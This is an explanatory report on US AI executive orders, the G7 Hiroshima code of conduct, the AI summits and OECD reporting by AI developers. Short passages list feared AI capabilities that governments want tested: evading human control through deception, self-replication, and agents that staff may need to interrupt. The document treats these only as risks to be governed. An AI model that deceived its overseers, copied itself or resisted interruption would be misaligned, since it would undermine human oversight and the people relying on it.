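# US executive action on AI, the G7 Hiroshima process and the AI summits

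## What executive orders, the G7 and the AI summits can each bind

Since 2023, American presidents have made most federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) by executive order, a written directive from the president to federal agencies. Over the same period, the United States and its allies have worked out what they expect of AI developers through the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of seven rich democracies plus the European Union, and through a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The domestic and international texts share many phrases but differ in legal force. An executive order binds the agencies it addresses. G7 statements and summit declarations are not legally binding, so governments that join them and companies that promise to follow them can stop without breaking any law.

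### Executive orders

Neither the Constitution nor any statute gives presidents a general power to issue executive orders, though it is widely accepted that they have one. *Executive Orders* (2021), Richards's introduction for the Congressional Research Service, explains that an order has legal force only if it rests on the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution or on power delegated by Congress. The Supreme Court enforced that limit in 1952, when it struck down President Truman's order for his Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running through a strike. The Court found that neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power.

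Executive orders direct government officials and, as a House committee wrote in 1957, "usually affect private individuals only indirectly". They may not cover every official either. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's AI order of 30 October 2023, defined "agency" to exclude independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023).

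A president can command a company only if an existing statute allows it. The usual example is the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents allocate materials and make firms put defence contracts first. President Trump invoked it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants open during the pandemic, and Biden cited it in 2023 to demand reports from developers of the most powerful AI models. By contrast, Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, on AI and cybersecurity, contains only voluntary provisions for the AI industry, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry*. The order's text rules out any reading that would create "a mandatory governmental licensing, pre-clearance, or permitting requirement". A developer's duties under an executive order therefore depend on whether the president has backed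 the request with a statute.

An executive order remains in force after the president who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down, Congress overrides it or a president revokes it. Congress seldom overrides an order, because a president who likes the order can veto the repeal; one study that Richards cites found that Congress had modified fewer than 4% of orders. Presidents often revoke earlier orders. In 1992 the first President Bush ordered most federal contractors to post a notice telling workers that they need not join a union. Clinton revoked the order, the second Bush revoked Clinton's revocation, and Obama revoked that. Biden's AI order lasted less than fifteen months before Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

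Revoking an executive order cancels its instructions but does not automatically undo what agencies built while it was in force. When Obama revoked two of Bush's orders on rulemaking, he also had to tell agencies to rescind the rules and guidelines they had written under those orders. The government's AI testing body continued under a new name after the 2023 order was revoked.

### The G7 and the OECD

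The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Its work is plurilateral, agreed by a limited group of states, whereas a multilateral body such as the United Nations is open to most or all states. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025), the group has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members". One member holds the presidency for a calendar year, chooses the themes, hosts the meetings and supplies the staff. France holds the presidency in 2026, and the United States takes over in 2027.

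Between summits, the leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, negotiate the texts. The group usually decides by consensus, as G7/G20 Documents' *About G7* notes, so a government can generally keep out a sentence it dislikes. When the members disagree too much, they publish less. The leaders issued no joint communiqué in 2025 or 2026, only separate statements on single subjects, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?*.

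None of these texts has legal force, but they still carry considerable political weight because of the members' combined economic power, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven*. Members' high compliance with commitments that nobody can enforce is some evidence of that weight. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, put members' compliance with the group's AI and quantum-computing commitments at 74%, and American compliance at 76%. For the AI, quantum and digital commitments of the 2025 summit, the average was 91% and the American figure 84%. These rates may overstate the G7's influence, though, because a text that needs every member's consent will tend to include things the members were going to do anyway.

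The G7's main work on AI is the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan began during its 2023 presidency. It produced guiding principles and a code of conduct, the Hiroshima code, which lists 11 voluntary actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code is unusual for the G7 because it is addressed to companies. Countries outside the G7 can join a Friends Group, which had grown to 66 countries by March 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology by the advocacy organisation Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP).

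The G7 has no staff of its own, so the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris with a permanent secretariat, runs the programme for the Hiroshima code. The G7 asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring voluntary adoption of the code, and in February 2025 the OECD launched the reporting framework, a questionnaire in which organisations describe their own practices. The OECD publishes the answers in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, but this role gives it no power over the companies.

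### The AI summits

The AI summits are looser still, with no fixed membership. After Bletchley Park, governments met in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024, in Paris on 10–11 February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. The host decides whom to invite and what to discuss. Each government then decides whether to sign the declaration, which is voluntary even for signatories.

Observers differ on how settled the series has become. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, described a shift from ad hoc gatherings to a more structured, recurring process. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, updated after New Delhi, still found informal governance, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. Both descriptions fit, because summits are scheduled through 2028 but nobody carries the work from one host to the next.

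As host of the next meeting, in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027, the Swiss government needed no other country's consent to choose a motto and priorities, appoint a delegate or plan a budget. BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reported that in February 2026 the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said the meeting would concentrate on AI and international law and on commonly accepted global rules. By August his government had chosen the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities: AI as a motor of innovation and social progress, and its reliable and responsible use. In La Télé's report, *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026), neither priority mentions international law. The government also appointed the former CERN director-general Fabiola Gianotti as delegate and planned costs of nearly six million francs.

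The United Nations has started its own multilateral process, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026 (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026).

### Joining and leaving without Congress

*International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023) distinguishes three forms that an American promise to a foreign government can take. A treaty binds the country under international law and needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. An executive agreement is also binding under international law but does not need the Senate's consent in this way. A non-binding instrument creates no legal obligation, though it may carry moral and political weight. The Hiroshima code and the summit declarations are non-binding instruments.

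Presidents say they can make non-binding promises alone. In every legal statement it has published on a non-binding instrument through July 2026, the State Department has given the same justification, that under Article II the president represents the nation in foreign affairs and may choose the form its diplomacy takes. It used that reasoning for a multilateral understanding on the military use of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). The argument is less secure than its regular use suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* notes that the Constitution does not state the source of this authority, that members of Congress have long disputed its scope, and that the Supreme Court has never addressed it.

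Congress has secured information about non-binding instruments, but no vote on them. Since a 2022 amendment to the Case-Zablocki Act, the Secretary of State must send Congress each month the text and legal basis of those that "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on foreign policy. The leading members of the two foreign affairs committees can also make a written request for a particular text. Instruments that rest on military or intelligence authorities are exempt.

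Mulligan reasons that if a president can make a political commitment alone, a president can also withdraw from it alone. By contrast, the United States joined the World Health Organization under a 1948 statute that reserved a right to leave on one year's notice. When the Trump administration announced its withdrawal in 2020, it had to wait out the year, and Biden cancelled the notice before it took effect. A G7 statement or summit declaration has no such notice period. There is no legal agreement to terminate, and a disappointed ally cannot challenge the withdrawal in court. The consequences of withdrawing are political, and an administration that disliked the commitment in the first place may not consider them serious.

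A president who wants to make such a promise binding on companies at home faces the limit that stopped Truman. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a presidential memorandum meant to carry out a ruling of the International Court of Justice had no legal effect, because the president had drawn on no power from the Constitution or from Congress. A voluntary code is a weaker basis for presidential action than an international court's ruling, so an order that turned the Hiroshima code into duties for developers would need its own statutory authority.

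### Which agencies do the work

Much of the contact between American AI policy and foreign governments runs through the Commerce Department, whose parts have very different powers.

| Part of the Commerce Department | Role | Power over AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Develops measurement methods and technical guidance; takes part in standards work | None; companies adopt its guidance by choice |
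| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), inside NIST | Tests advanced models; called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 | None of its own; developers cooperate voluntarily |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Administers export controls on chips and other sensitive technology | Binding; it can require a licence and penalise violations |
| International Trade Administration | Promotes American exports and works against foreign trade barriers | It mainly helps AI companies sell abroad |
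| National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) | Advises the president on telecommunications and information policy | None over AI developers |

A foreign government may deal with the US Commerce Department as both a scientific partner and a licensing authority. Within the department, CAISI can compare test results with a foreign institute while the Bureau of Industry and Security decides what that institute's country may buy.

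The State Department conducts the diplomacy and tracks what other agencies promise. An agency that signs an international agreement, or a non-binding instrument covered by the Case-Zablocki Act, must send the text to the Secretary of State within 15 days. It must also consult the Secretary before concluding a binding agreement.

The White House oversees both departments. Its Office of Management and Budget circulates draft executive orders to the agencies for comment, often in three rounds, before Justice Department lawyers check them. The Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council coordinate AI policy across government, and the president's sherpa negotiates for the G7 summit.

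### Three grades of alignment

In diplomacy, "alignment" means consistency between policies, and governments claim it for arrangements that vary widely in strength. AI researchers usually use the word to mean getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend.

Shared wording binds the least. Biden put "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" in the title of his 2023 executive order, and the OECD (2026) uses the same three adjectives to describe the AI that its reporting framework is meant to promote. Common language helps officials negotiate, but it is easy to change. The G7's digital ministers wrote of "secure, responsible and trustworthy" AI instead in their May 2026 declaration.

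Sharing technical methods requires more of both sides, because two testing bodies have to agree on what to measure and how, so that a result in London means the same as a result in Washington. The American and British institutes did this when they jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, and they published their report that November. Wider agreement is at an early stage. In its May 2026 declaration, the G7 (2026) promised only to "initiate discussions" on making AI risk assessments comparable, with the OECD and members of the International Network, the group of government testing bodies founded in November 2024.

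Under mutual reliance, one authority accepts another's finding in place of its own. American and European medicines regulators do this with inspections of drug factories, which spares manufacturers a second visit. The reporting framework for the Hiroshima code has no such arrangement for developers. The OECD warns participants that a report "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". A company that fully describes its safety testing in a report may still have to satisfy every other authority separately.

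### Timeline, May 2023 to December 2026

- May 2023: G7 leaders launch the Hiroshima AI Process.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110; the G7 releases the Hiroshima code.
- 1–2 November 2023: The United Kingdom hosts the first AI summit at Bletchley Park.
- 21–22 May 2024: South Korea and the United Kingdom hold the Seoul summit.
- November 2024: Government testing bodies found the International Network.
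- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- 7 February 2025: The OECD launches the reporting framework.
- 10–11 February 2025: France hosts the Paris summit.
- June 2025: The Commerce Department renames its AI Safety Institute CAISI.
- December 2025: Trump signs an order aimed at state AI laws.
- February 2026: India hosts the New Delhi summit.
- May 2026: The OECD releases version 2.0 of the reporting framework.
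- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- June 2026: The Commerce Department restricts foreign access to leading American models.
- 15–17 June 2026: G7 leaders meet at Évian, France, and hold a session with AI executives.
- July 2026: The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for the first time.
- 12 August 2026: Switzerland sets the outline of the 2027 Geneva summit.
- 31 December 2026: France's G7 presidency ends and the American one follows.

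## How the 2023 executive order was fitted to the Hiroshima code and the Bletchley summit

In the second half of 2023 the Biden administration was negotiating with AI companies while drafting an executive order and helping to write the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. The companies made their promises in July. The order and the code came out on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley Park summit opened. American officials presented all of this as one policy. They had a good case on wording, since many of the code's phrases match the companies' promises, but the case is much weaker on duties, because the order's main demands on developers rested on a defence statute and produced reports that the public could not read.

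### The company promises of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 Biden convened seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight voluntary commitments, according to the White House announcement preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies promised to test their models before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that determine what a model produces, and to make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. They agreed to put watermarks or similar marks on AI-generated content, report publicly on what their systems could and could not do, research societal risks, and develop AI systems for problems such as cancer and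 climate change.

The full text of the commitments was narrower than the announcement. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commitments that mention particular models cover only generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The administration called them only a first step towards binding obligations.

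The US government planned from the start to take the promises abroad. The following week, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo wrote in an op-ed, *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly*, that the United States would work through the Hiroshima Process to "expand and internationalise these commitments". They hoped the G7's work would inform a code of conduct for companies and governments, and common regulatory principles for states.

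The White House also named 20 governments it had consulted on the commitments. They included the other six G7 countries, as well as India, Kenya, Nigeria and Singapore, but not the European Union. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined on 12 September. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) repeated the list of governments and described the commitments as complementing Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima Process and the coming British summit. In July 2024, Apple became the sixteenth company to join.

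A list of governments shows how widely American officials talked. It gives no idea of what anyone asked for, or whether the White House changed a word as a result. The text of the Hiroshima code is better evidence of influence, and the influence seems to have run outward from Washington. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* follows the July commitments almost word for word in several places:

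- Both texts ask developers to examine whether a model can copy itself, with "self-replicate" or "self-replicating" in quotation marks.
- Both add that offensive cyber capabilities may have "useful defensive applications".
- Both suggest "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who find flaws.
- Both want provenance data to identify the model that made a piece of content, but not the user.

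One passage of the code refers to "organizations making these commitments", which is odd in a document that mostly recommends actions. The White House text repeatedly uses the phrase "companies making this commitment", and the drafters may have carried the wording over. *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, by the July signatory Inflection AI, described the code as building on the White House commitments so that they would operate globally.

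The G7 added to what it borrowed. The code has separate actions on risk management policies, technical standards, and personal data and intellectual property, none of which had its own heading in July. It also asks developers to consider threats to democratic values and human rights, and the risk of a chain reaction that harms a whole city or community.

### 30 October to 2 November

In July, the White House had claimed to have consulted foreign governments on the commitments themselves. When Biden signed Executive Order 14110, it claimed only to have "consulted widely on AI governance frameworks", and it added the European Union to the list of those consulted (*President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). This does not show that any foreign government saw a draft of the order. The White House also said that the day's actions would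 "support and complement" the Hiroshima Process, the British summit, India's chairmanship of the Global Partnership on AI, and discussions at the United Nations.

In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), issued the same day, the G7 leaders welcomed the code, called on developers to commit to it and looked forward to the British summit. They did not mention the American order or name any company that had accepted the code. In *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles*, the European Commission promised that the code would have its first signatories "in the near future".

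At the signing ceremony, Vice President Kamala Harris said she and Biden intended their domestic actions to "serve as a model for international action". Biden praised the G7 for the first international code of conduct on AI (White House, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, 2023). Harris and Raimondo then went to Bletchley Park, where they announced a new AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department and governments agreed to the Bletchley Declaration.

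The order itself was vaguer about its international setting. In its statement of principles, Biden promised to work with allies on a framework for managing AI's risks and to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". Section 11, on American leadership abroad, does not name the G7, the Hiroshima code or the summit, so it did not instruct any agency to apply the code. The explicit links are in the speeches and fact sheets, which are not binding.

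### What section 4.2 required of developers

Section 4.2 was the part of the order with legal force over AI companies. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act to collect information from developers of "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly capable models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. These tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception.

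Because developers cannot know in advance exactly what a model will be able to do, the order used computing power as an interim test. It told the Commerce Department to require reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report their location and total capacity if the cluster could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that capacity would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed, and longer in practice.

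Developers above the line had to tell Commerce about three things:

1. their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
2. who owned and held the model weights, and what physical and digital security surrounded them;
3. how the model had performed in red-teaming, meaning organised attempts to find flaws and dangerous capabilities, and what the company had done in response.

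Section 4.2 was much weaker than Biden's description at the signing, where he said companies would have to "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe before anyone could use them. The section set no pass mark, gave Commerce no power to hold back a release, and did not clearly oblige a company to test at all. Until NIST had written its guidance, a company had to report the results of any red-teaming it had conducted on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence on real or virtual events, and self-replication, so a company that had done no such testing would have had no results to report.

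Commerce had 90 days, until 28 January 2024. On 26 January, its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September 2024 the bureau proposed replacing this one-off survey with a permanent system, described in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Every quarter, a company would notify the bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations that it planned within six months. The bureau would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company whose activity fell below the threshold would still have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

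The proposed rule also went slightly beyond the order's three subjects by adding "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models. This might have allowed the bureau to ask about accidents after release, which the order did not list.

Few companies would have had to report. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters, and noted that few if any models then in use exceeded the model threshold. The system was mainly a way for the government to learn about the next generation of models before their release.

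Outsiders could not easily check how well the reporting requirement worked. On 29 January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to compel the reports. Stanford HAI, a university institute that tracked the order line by line, rated it only "in progress", partly because Commerce had not disclosed which companies had to comply. By October 2024 the White House had reported that companies had notified Commerce of their red-team results, training plans and large computing clusters, but it published none of the contents.

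The choice of statute also shaped the purpose of the reports. Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to keep the country able to supply its own defence, so the bureau had to justify its questions on defence grounds. It first cited the use of AI in military aircraft, signals intelligence and cybersecurity software, then argued that the government needed to know whether enough models would be available to defence contractors and whether those models would be reliable, secure against theft and hard for enemies to misuse. The signatories of the G7 code share some of those worries, but they do not have to show that a risk bears on defence before asking a developer about it.

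Section 4.2 also addressed foreign developers who used American cloud companies. Under a separate emergency powers statute, the order told Commerce to propose rules requiring those companies to report foreign clients who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce proposed such a rule in January 2024. The September proposal applied to American citizens and permanent residents, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States, so a foreign laboratory that trained its models on its own computers in Paris or Tokyo would have had no reporting duty under it.

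### The international tasks in section 11

Section 11 of the order set tasks for government departments. Most had deadlines, and the White House reported in October 2024 that agencies had met every deadline that fell in the first year.

| Task | Lead department | Deadline | Position in October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build an international framework for AI risks, and encourage allies to support voluntary commitments like those of July 2023 | State, with White House offices | None | Continuing; the administration cited a UN resolution, the summits and a planned network of testing institutes |
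| Plan for global engagement on AI standards | Commerce, with State | 26 July 2024 | Complete |
| Report on priority actions under the standards plan | Commerce | 180 days after the plan | Due in late January 2025 |
| *AI in Global Development Playbook* and *Global AI Research Agenda* | State and the US Agency for International Development, with Commerce and science agencies | 29 October 2024 | Both published |
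| Plan to encourage other countries to adopt American AI safety guidelines for critical infrastructure | Homeland Security, with State | 26 July 2024 | Complete |
| Report on priority actions to reduce cross-border risks to infrastructure | Homeland Security | 180 days after the plan | Due in late January 2025 |

The UN resolution was the broadest of these results. The General Assembly adopted it unanimously, with more than 100 co-sponsors, including China. Like the G7 code, it did not bind companies.

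Most of the work consisted of promoting American texts abroad. Commerce had to base its standards work on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, and on the American national standards strategy. The development playbook had to incorporate the same NIST framework. Homeland Security's plan was meant to spread the department's own guidelines. The order made weaker provision for foreign influence on American policy. It told agencies to take account of allies' views "as feasible", in a list that also included industry, academia and labour unions. It also told the State Department to develop common regulatory principles for foreign nations, but set no deadline for this work, which would have required negotiation.

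Several domestic tasks also mattered for the G7 and the summits. NIST had 270 days to write guidance on generative AI, secure software development and red-teaming. Commerce had 240 days to report on ways of labelling AI-generated content. It also had to study models whose weights anyone can download, and to consider international mechanisms for managing them. The department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* lists risk management frameworks, a report on labelling and a report on downloadable weights among its results. It describes the frameworks as voluntary.

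### The 11 actions beside the order

The Hiroshima code has no computing threshold. It is for organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems", which may include universities and public bodies as well as companies, and asks them to act in proportion to the risk. In shortened form, its 11 actions are:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, with internal and independent testing.
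2. Look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with them.
3. Publish reports on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses.
4. Share information and report incidents among developers, governments, civil society and academia.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
7. Develop ways for users to identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks.
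8. Give priority to research on societal, safety and security risks.
9. Give priority to systems that address problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, use them.
11. Manage the quality of data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The table compares six of these subjects with the order. "Mandatory" applies only to companies above the thresholds in section 4.2.

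| Subject | What the code asks of developers | What the order did |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing (action 1) | Test at several checkpoints, especially before release, with some independent external testing | **Guidance** on how to test; **mandatory** private reporting of red-team results |
| Incident reporting (actions 2 and 4) | Keep records of incidents and share relevant information with other developers, authorities and the public | **Silent** for developers in general; a separate federal programme would receive reports of harm from AI in health care |
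| Security of model weights (action 6) | Store weights securely, limit access and detect insider threats | **Mandatory** private reporting of the measures in place; no minimum level of security |
| Content provenance (action 7) | Use watermarks or other methods where technically feasible | **Guidance** from Commerce, and separate guidance for the government's own content |
| Technical standards (action 10) | Contribute to international standards and use them where appropriate | **Guidance** to promote industry standards, and a plan for government work abroad; no duty on developers |
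| Public reporting (action 3) | Publish a transparency report for every significant new release | **Silent**; reports under section 4.2 were confidential |

### How closely the order and the code matched

The legal scholars Habuka and Socol de la Osa wrote in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* that the code "aligns closely with existing policies across G7 members". This is plainly true of the American commitments of July 2023. It is also true of the subjects the order covers, since the order and the code both address red-teaming, weight security, watermarking, standards and the concern about self-replicating models.

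The claim that the order matched the Hiroshima code is harder to defend on reporting, because the two called for different information to go to different audiences. If a company planned a training run above 10^26 operations in 2024, section 4.2 of the order called for it to give Commerce information on the run while it was still a plan, followed by any red-team results. The code called for a public account of the model's evaluations, limits and risks at release. The company could have complied with the order while publishing nothing and so ignoring action 3 of the code. Even if it had published an excellent transparency report, it would still have had to report to Commerce.

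One reasonable argument for keeping the American reports private is that they could include details of how a model might help someone build a weapon, which would be reckless to publish. The July commitments likewise required companies to publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities only as far as was responsible. The code also encourages developers to share information with public authorities, so a confidential report to Commerce would have served part of action 4. On this view, the confidential and public reports were complementary, and companies could use one set of tests for both.

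Neither the order nor the proposed rule linked companies' reports to the US government with the international process. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act barred Commerce from publishing or disclosing what companies submitted, unless the president found that withholding it was contrary to the national defence. The September proposal included no public summary and no procedure for passing results to another G7 government. An ally that wanted to know whether an American model was dangerous would have had to rely on what the developer chose to publish, or on a separate arrangement with the developer or the US government.

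The order is compatible with the code because the code leaves each jurisdiction free to implement its actions in its own way. This is a weak test, since a government could have adopted a public register of models, a licensing system or no new rules at all and still claimed the same. By the end of 2023 the United States and its partners had a shared vocabulary and a similar list of risks, and NIST's guidance was a start on shared methods. However, nothing in the order let a report made in one country substitute for a report in another.

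### What lapsed in January 2025, and what survived

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. This ended the requirement for developers to keep reporting to Commerce. The quarterly reporting system was still a proposal and never took effect. The proposed rule on foreign cloud customers lost the presidential instruction behind its AI provisions. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, which is a statute, but Commerce was no longer under orders to use it to require these reports.

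The order's revocation also left several international tasks half finished. Follow-up reports on the standards plan and on critical infrastructure were due within days, and guidance for labelling the government's own digital content was due by about June 2025. The State Department no longer had a presidential instruction to seek voluntary commitments abroad like those American companies had made in 2023.

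Revoking the order had less effect on finished documents. NIST's risk frameworks, Commerce's study of downloadable weights and the development playbook were already public, so companies and foreign governments could keep using them. The AI Safety Institute also continued, renamed CAISI. The revocation did not lift the statutory bar on disclosing information that companies had already submitted.

The revocation of the order did not cancel the July 2023 commitments, which had never depended on it. The companies that made them had intended to keep them until regulation covered the same issues, and the revocation removed the closest federal equivalent to such regulation. The Hiroshima code was also unaffected, because a US president cannot revoke a G7 text alone. From January 2025, American developers that had been answering mandatory questions from the Commerce Department were left with voluntary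 commitments at the federal level and a voluntary code at the G7 level.

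## How companies report against the Hiroshima code

On 7 February 2025, eighteen days after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, the OECD opened the reporting framework for the Hiroshima code. Within ten weeks, the American developers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had all publicly described their safety practices on its common form. Their reports give a fair idea of how each company organises its safety work, but they are a poor guide to the safety of any particular model because the form covers a whole organisation and nobody checks the answers.

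### From submission to publication

An organisation of any size, in any line of business, can report under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The code is meant for developers of the most advanced systems, but the participants include the Paris transport operator RATP and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea.

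The organisation fills in the form online and confirms that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff then check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They may ask for supporting information that stays private, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD publishes each report in full on its website. It also lists organisations that commit to the code and complete the form, with their logos, under the HAIP Brand. This listing does not certify that an organisation complies with the code or endorse its practices or AI systems.

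It is less clear who is supposed to read the reports. Bogen and colleagues suggest business customers choosing a supplier, other developers comparing practices, researchers and policymakers. They recommend that the OECD specify its intended audiences. OECD staff read the reports for periodic analyses. Organisations had until 1 September 2026 to submit reports for the next analysis.

The OECD has been inconsistent about updates. Under the pilot rules an organisation must complete the form at least every 12 months, whereas the OECD announcement of version 2.0 only "invited" annual updates. An organisation that never reports faces no penalty beyond its absence from the list. One that reports and then lets more than a year pass can lose its listing. The OECD may also delist an organisation that:

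- turns out to be based in an ineligible country;
- does not answer a request for further information in time;
- gave inaccurate information, or acted out of line with its own report.

The last of these grounds is the closest the framework comes to enforcement. OECD staff do not check the answers, so a journalist, a customer or a former employee would probably have to expose a false one. Delisting would not necessarily remove the report itself. SoftBank's report of April 2025 was still on the OECD site at the end of November 2026, although the company had not filed another.

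### Who has reported

The OECD tested a draft of the form between 9 July and 6 September 2024 with 20 organisations from 10 countries, including AI developers, start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting framework* (2024). The first reports, published in April 2025, came from 19 organisations, and the total had reached 25 by the end of the year. Studies of this first round cover slightly different numbers of reports because their cut-off dates differ.

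When the OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, according to the OECD (2026). The OECD published 31 reports on 2 October and four more in November. By then, fewer than half of the organisations that had pledged had a new report on the site.

Of the 31 reports in October, 16 came from organisations that had taken part in the first round, apparently including Google. Nine first-round participants had not returned. French organisations submitted nine of the 31 reports, up from none in the first round. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and the launch took place in Paris, so an active host government may increase participation more than the form itself does.

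The leading American developers stood as follows on 30 November 2026.

| Company | First version | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April 2025 | October 2026 |
| Google | April 2025 | October 2026, apparently |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | October 2026 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | October 2026 |
| Amazon | October 2025 | Pledged, but not published |
| Meta, Nvidia, xAI | None | None |

Of the seven companies that made commitments at the White House in July 2023, only Meta and Inflection have never reported.

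### What version 2.0 changed

The first questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions in seven sections:

1. identifying and evaluating risks;
2. managing risks and securing information;
3. publishing information about AI systems;
4. governing the organisation and handling incidents;
5. marking AI-generated content;
6. researching safety and societal risks;
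7. using AI for human and global benefit.

Nearly all the questions came with an empty box, and organisations could write as much or as little as they liked.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* keeps the seven sections, and each still refers to the actions in the code that it covers. It now has 31 numbered questions, many with several parts. Most offer a list of practices to tick, followed by a request for details. Respondents first state whether they develop models, build applications or deploy other people's systems, and the form marks which questions suit each role. The OECD piloted this version with organisations from seven countries and hoped it would be easier for small firms.

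Some of the new questions are more demanding than the old ones. Developers have to state who can approve a model's deployment, what evidence that person needs and which safeguards must be in place first. Several questions deal with AI agents, which can plan and use tools with some autonomy. They cover, for example, whether staff can interrupt an agent and how the organisation watches for problems when several agents interact. Organisations that use outside testers also have to state whether any institute from the International Network took part.

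Version 2.0 also draws on promises that companies made at the AI summits. A note on risk thresholds cites the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and questions about testing in under-represented languages and publishing statistics on how people use AI come from the New Delhi commitments. A company can therefore report on its G7 and summit promises in one place.

The tick-boxes make reports easier to compare, but some of them convey little. Under copyright, a developer can tick that its training is a "non-consumptive use" of data, or that it prepares data by a "transformative" process. AI companies use terms like these to defend themselves in American copyright cases. A tick there shows the company's legal position, but not which books or articles it copied. A company that spent two days on internal red-teaming could also tick the same box as one with a permanent team of specialists, and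 only their written answers would show the difference.

### Inside three American reports

In the first round, Anthropic's report ran to 10 pages, OpenAI's to 30 and Microsoft's to 60, according to Bogen and colleagues. All three companies had to explain how they test whether a model is fit to move beyond development.

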